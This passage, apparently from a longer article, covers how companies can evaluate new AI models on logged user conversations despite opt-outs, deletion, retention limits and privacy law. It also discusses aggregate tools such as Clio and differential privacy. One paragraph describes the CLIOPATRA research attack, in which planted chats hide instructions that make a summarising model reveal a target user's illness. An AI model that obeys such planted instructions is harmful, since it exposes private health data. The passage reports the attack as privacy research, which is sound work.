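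$$\text{true rate} = \text{logged rate}\times\left(1+q(k-1)\right)$$

Comparing two models on the same log cancels this error only if $k$ is the same for both. Suppose a new model lowers the fault rate from 1% to 0.8% among users in the log but raises it from 2% to 2.6% among those who opted out. The log shows the rate falling by a fifth, while the true rate across all users rises from 1.30% to 1.34%.

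The company can correct the estimate if it knows why the rates differ. Suppose the old model's fault affects 3% of medical questions and 0.5% of all others. Medical questions make up 20% of conversations from users in the log and 60% from users who opted out, which produces the rates of 1% and 2%. If the company knows that 32% of all conversations are medical, it can weight the logged ones to match and get 0.32 × 3% + 0.68 × 0.5% = 1.3%. The correction needs only one aggregate figure about the excluded users, but the company's terms may not allow it to collect even that. The correction fails if the excluded users ask different kinds of medical questions, such as more personal ones.

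Users also delete conversations later. If they delete 40% of the conversations that contain the fault but only 10% of the others, a true fault rate of 1% falls to 0.67% in the conversations that remain.

Changing the default setting can also change who is in the log. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes how Anthropic went from training on consumer chats only if users opted in to including them unless users opted out. If a company's fault rate changes at the same time as its default setting, the cause may be a change in the users rather than in the model.

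### De-identification

Before running its simulations, OpenAI automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information from the conversations. Without a link between conversations, an evaluator can't tell whether a user came back the next week or account for the correlation between the same user's outcomes.

Removing names also changes the context the new model receives. A model may treat a letter full of placeholders as a template or a test, and it can't check whether two invoices belong to the same customer if both names are gone. Giving each name its own invented replacement and using it throughout the conversation reduces both problems.

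Automatic removal also misses some identifying details. If a program catches 99% of them and a conversation contains 20, there is an 18% chance that at least one remains. Ordinary facts can also identify someone when combined. In a town of 50,000 people, about 310 are women of any given age. If one in 1,000 people has a certain illness, a conversation that mentions the town, age, sex and illness probably describes only one person.

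### Short retention

The table shows the main terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. The terms for OpenAI's API date from 2025. The other terms come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *API and data retention*.

| Service | How long the company keeps conversations | Use for improving models |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | If the user's setting allows it |
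| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No |
| OpenAI API | 30 days, or not at all under a zero-retention agreement | Not by default |
| Claude consumer plans, training allowed | Up to five years in de-identified form | Yes |
| Claude consumer plans, training refused | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No |
| Claude API, most models | Not kept by default | Only with express permission |
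| Claude API, Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on | At least 30 days | Only with express permission |

These limits have exceptions. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them, and may keep the scores from those systems for up to seven years.

When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. Rated conversations can therefore outlast unrated ones, which skews an old log toward users who leave ratings. The stored copy omits raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, so an evaluator can regenerate an answer about a Drive document only if the user pasted the relevant text into the conversation.

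The 30-day minimum for Fable and Mythos models exists for safety monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some kinds of misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests. A company shouldn't assume that it may test new models on data it keeps for this purpose, even if it never trains on that data.

A company that keeps each conversation for only 30 days can use it to test a model that is ready now, but not one that it trains next year. This may matter little for simple regeneration, because the most recent conversations may give the best forecasts anyway. It matters more when outcomes take weeks to appear, when use varies by season, or when the company wants to compare several generations of models on the same contexts.

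### When a court overrides the schedule

A court can suspend a company's deletion schedule. In 2025, The New York Times and other plaintiffs in a copyright case obtained an order requiring OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely, including chats users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-retention agreements, whose prompts and responses OpenAI never stores.

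OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. That October, the company said it would still store some conversations from April to September 2025, but none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team could open this archive, and only to meet legal obligations, so the order weakened users' privacy without giving evaluators any more data.

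In July 2026, the news organizations suing OpenAI asked the judge to penalize it for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on November 2 that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial.

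### European rules on reuse and records

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies reuse and store personal data. Under Article 5, a company must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. It may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require. If the company has suitable safeguards, later use for scientific research or statistics counts as compatible, and the company may store the data longer for those uses.

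An evaluation that produces only a fault rate arguably counts as a statistical use of the data, but training on the same conversations would need its own justification. A company can reduce the uncertainty by stating, when it collects the data, that one purpose is to evaluate later models. The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data, but removing names may not make a conversation anonymous, as the example of the town shows.

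The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically (Article 12). Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so a company needs to check which date applies to its product.

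These duties cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system. They don't require a company to store every full context for regenerating responses, and most general conversations with an assistant fall outside the high-risk category.

### Limited access and aggregates

A company can keep full conversations but let only software read them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced such a system, now called Anthropic Insights. One model briefly describes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A second model summarizes each remaining group, and a third checks the summaries for private information.

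Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the teams saw only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The teams first tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

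Aggregates can't replace the log, because a new model needs actual conversations to respond to. They can still help correct the results, as the 32% share of medical questions does in the earlier example. A company can also have a judge grade each conversation before deleting it and keep only the totals, but then it can't check the conversations for a problem it thinks of later, such as flattery.

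Filters and minimum group sizes don't guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats among real WildChat conversations. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and planted chats containing the same details and hidden instructions telling the summarizing model to reveal the target's illness. The attacker planted one chat fewer than the minimum group size, so the group met the minimum only if the target's chat joined it. The attack revealed the illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it named one. It succeeded less often when the system analyzed more conversations.

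Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned how practical the attack would be. Outside auditors of its 2026 pilot could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider whether outside researchers, or people who know them, might plant conversations for a study. The experiment shows that several layers of protection can fail at once, but the researchers did not attack the live system. One of them, Kairouz, also helped develop Urania, Google's alternative to Clio.

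### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a published result. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. The term $\delta$ allows a small exception to the limit and is often zero. If an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record mentions an illness, a result with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$ can raise that estimate to at most 73%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the maximum is about 52%.

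A common method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that changing one record can change the result. For inverse propensity weighting with outcomes between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ is the largest possible weight divided by the number of records. In the original example with short and long answers, the largest weight was 4.5 and the log had 1,000 records, so one record can change the estimate of 0.68 by at most 0.0045. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise has a scale of 0.045 and a standard deviation of √2 × 0.045, or about 0.064.

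| Records | ε | Sampling error | Added noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.080 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.0049 | 0.0006 | 0.0049 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0049 | 0.0064 | 0.0080 |

Privacy is therefore cheap in a large log with moderate weights. It is much more expensive when some choices are rare. Stewardson, White and Groce (2026), in *Differentially Private Average Treatment Effect Estimation by Propensity Score Blocking*, prove that for the difference between two options,

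$$\Delta=\frac{2C}{n\,\omega}$$

where outcomes lie between $-C$ and $C$, $n$ is the number of records and every propensity is at least $\omega$. Lowering the smallest propensity from 0.2 to 0.01 makes the noise 20 times larger. For whole responses, a single weight can exceed the number of records in the log, so the noise would overwhelm any estimate. Capping the weights reduces the noise but introduces bias.

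Repeated evaluations on the same log also weaken privacy, because their values of $\varepsilon$ add up. With a total budget of $\varepsilon = 1$, a company can publish ten evaluations at 0.1 each, but an eleventh would weaken its guarantee. A company that wants to test future models on the log therefore has to reserve part of the budget for them. If one person can contribute 20 records, protecting each person rather than each record can require 20 times as much noise.

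*Differentially Private Policy Evaluation* (Balle, Gomrokchi and Precup, 2016) presented the first private algorithms for evaluating a single fixed policy. On large datasets, they were about as accurate as non-private methods. *Privacy Preserving Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, Thomas and Miklau, 2019) extended the approach to logs collected under a different policy from the one being evaluated. Its method fits a model of the policy's value in many small steps. Each step uses one person's entire sequence of interactions, limits that sequence's influence and adds noise. In simulations where the logs came from the policy being evaluated, this method was more accurate than the earlier approach at the same level of privacy.

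Other methods handle logs with unknown propensities. *PrivATE* (2025) lets analysts protect either the labels alone or each whole record. Stewardson and colleagues use part of the privacy budget to estimate the propensities. A company that knows the probabilities it used to randomize doesn't need this step. Their best method groups records with similar propensities and adds noise to each group's counts and totals. It often reduced the error by 75% or more compared with earlier work.

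*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. Google used Urania to study how people create and edit images with Gemini (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*). From 2.1 million conversations, the researchers published about 800 group summaries and the share of conversations with each of 21 features, at a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04. No researcher looked at an image or an individual prompt. The privacy guarantee covers single conversations, so it is weaker for a user who had many.

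Differential privacy protects the published results but not the log itself. Google could describe how people used its image models, but testing the next model would still require the original prompts and images.

### Designs that keep more of the value

One option is a *consenting panel*, a group of users who agree to let the company keep their full contexts, including files, for several years. Anthropic already has a limited version, in which it may combine participants' interview answers with aggregate summaries of their Claude use. A panel of 5,000 people with 40 conversations each would provide 200,000 contexts, which is too few to measure very rare faults. Volunteers may differ from other users, and their files can still contain information about people who never agreed to share it.

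With *evaluation inside a secure environment*, the contexts stay on the company's servers and only aggregate results leave. In the 2026 pilot, for example, Anthropic kept all raw data and computation on its own servers. The new model has to run in the same environment, so an outside auditor could test a competitor's model on these contexts only if the competitor supplied it. Customers could also hold the data. Anthropic is introducing an option for businesses to keep safety-monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and a company could send evaluation software to such storage.

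A third option is *early regeneration followed by deletion*. The company runs every available candidate on recent conversations, grades the responses, keeps the totals and deletes the text within 30 days. It can't test future models on the deleted conversations, but it can compare them with older models by linking results over time. Suppose model B has half of A's fault rate on January's conversations, and model C has 80% of B's rate on June's. C's rate is then about 40% of A's, if these ratios don't depend on the month. Errors accumulate with each comparison, so four ratios with independent errors of 10% give a result with an error of about 20%.

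| Design | Later models it can test | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting panel | Any model, for as long as consent lasts | Rare faults, and problems specific to people who refuse |
| Secure environment | Any model that can run there before the data expire | Errors that only a human reader would notice |
| Early regeneration, then deletion | Only models that exist before the deadline, plus linked comparisons | Results on old contexts for new measures or new models |
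| Aggregates with public conversations | Any model | Faults that depend on private files or unusual requests |
| Weighted log of coarse choices, without text | New rules for the same choices, while the models stay the same | Anything about a new model's text |

A panel can also help check linked comparisons. If the links suggest that C's fault rate is 40% of A's, but regenerating the panel's contexts with both models gives 60%, at least one method is misleading, and the company can look for the cause while it still has the panel's full conversations.
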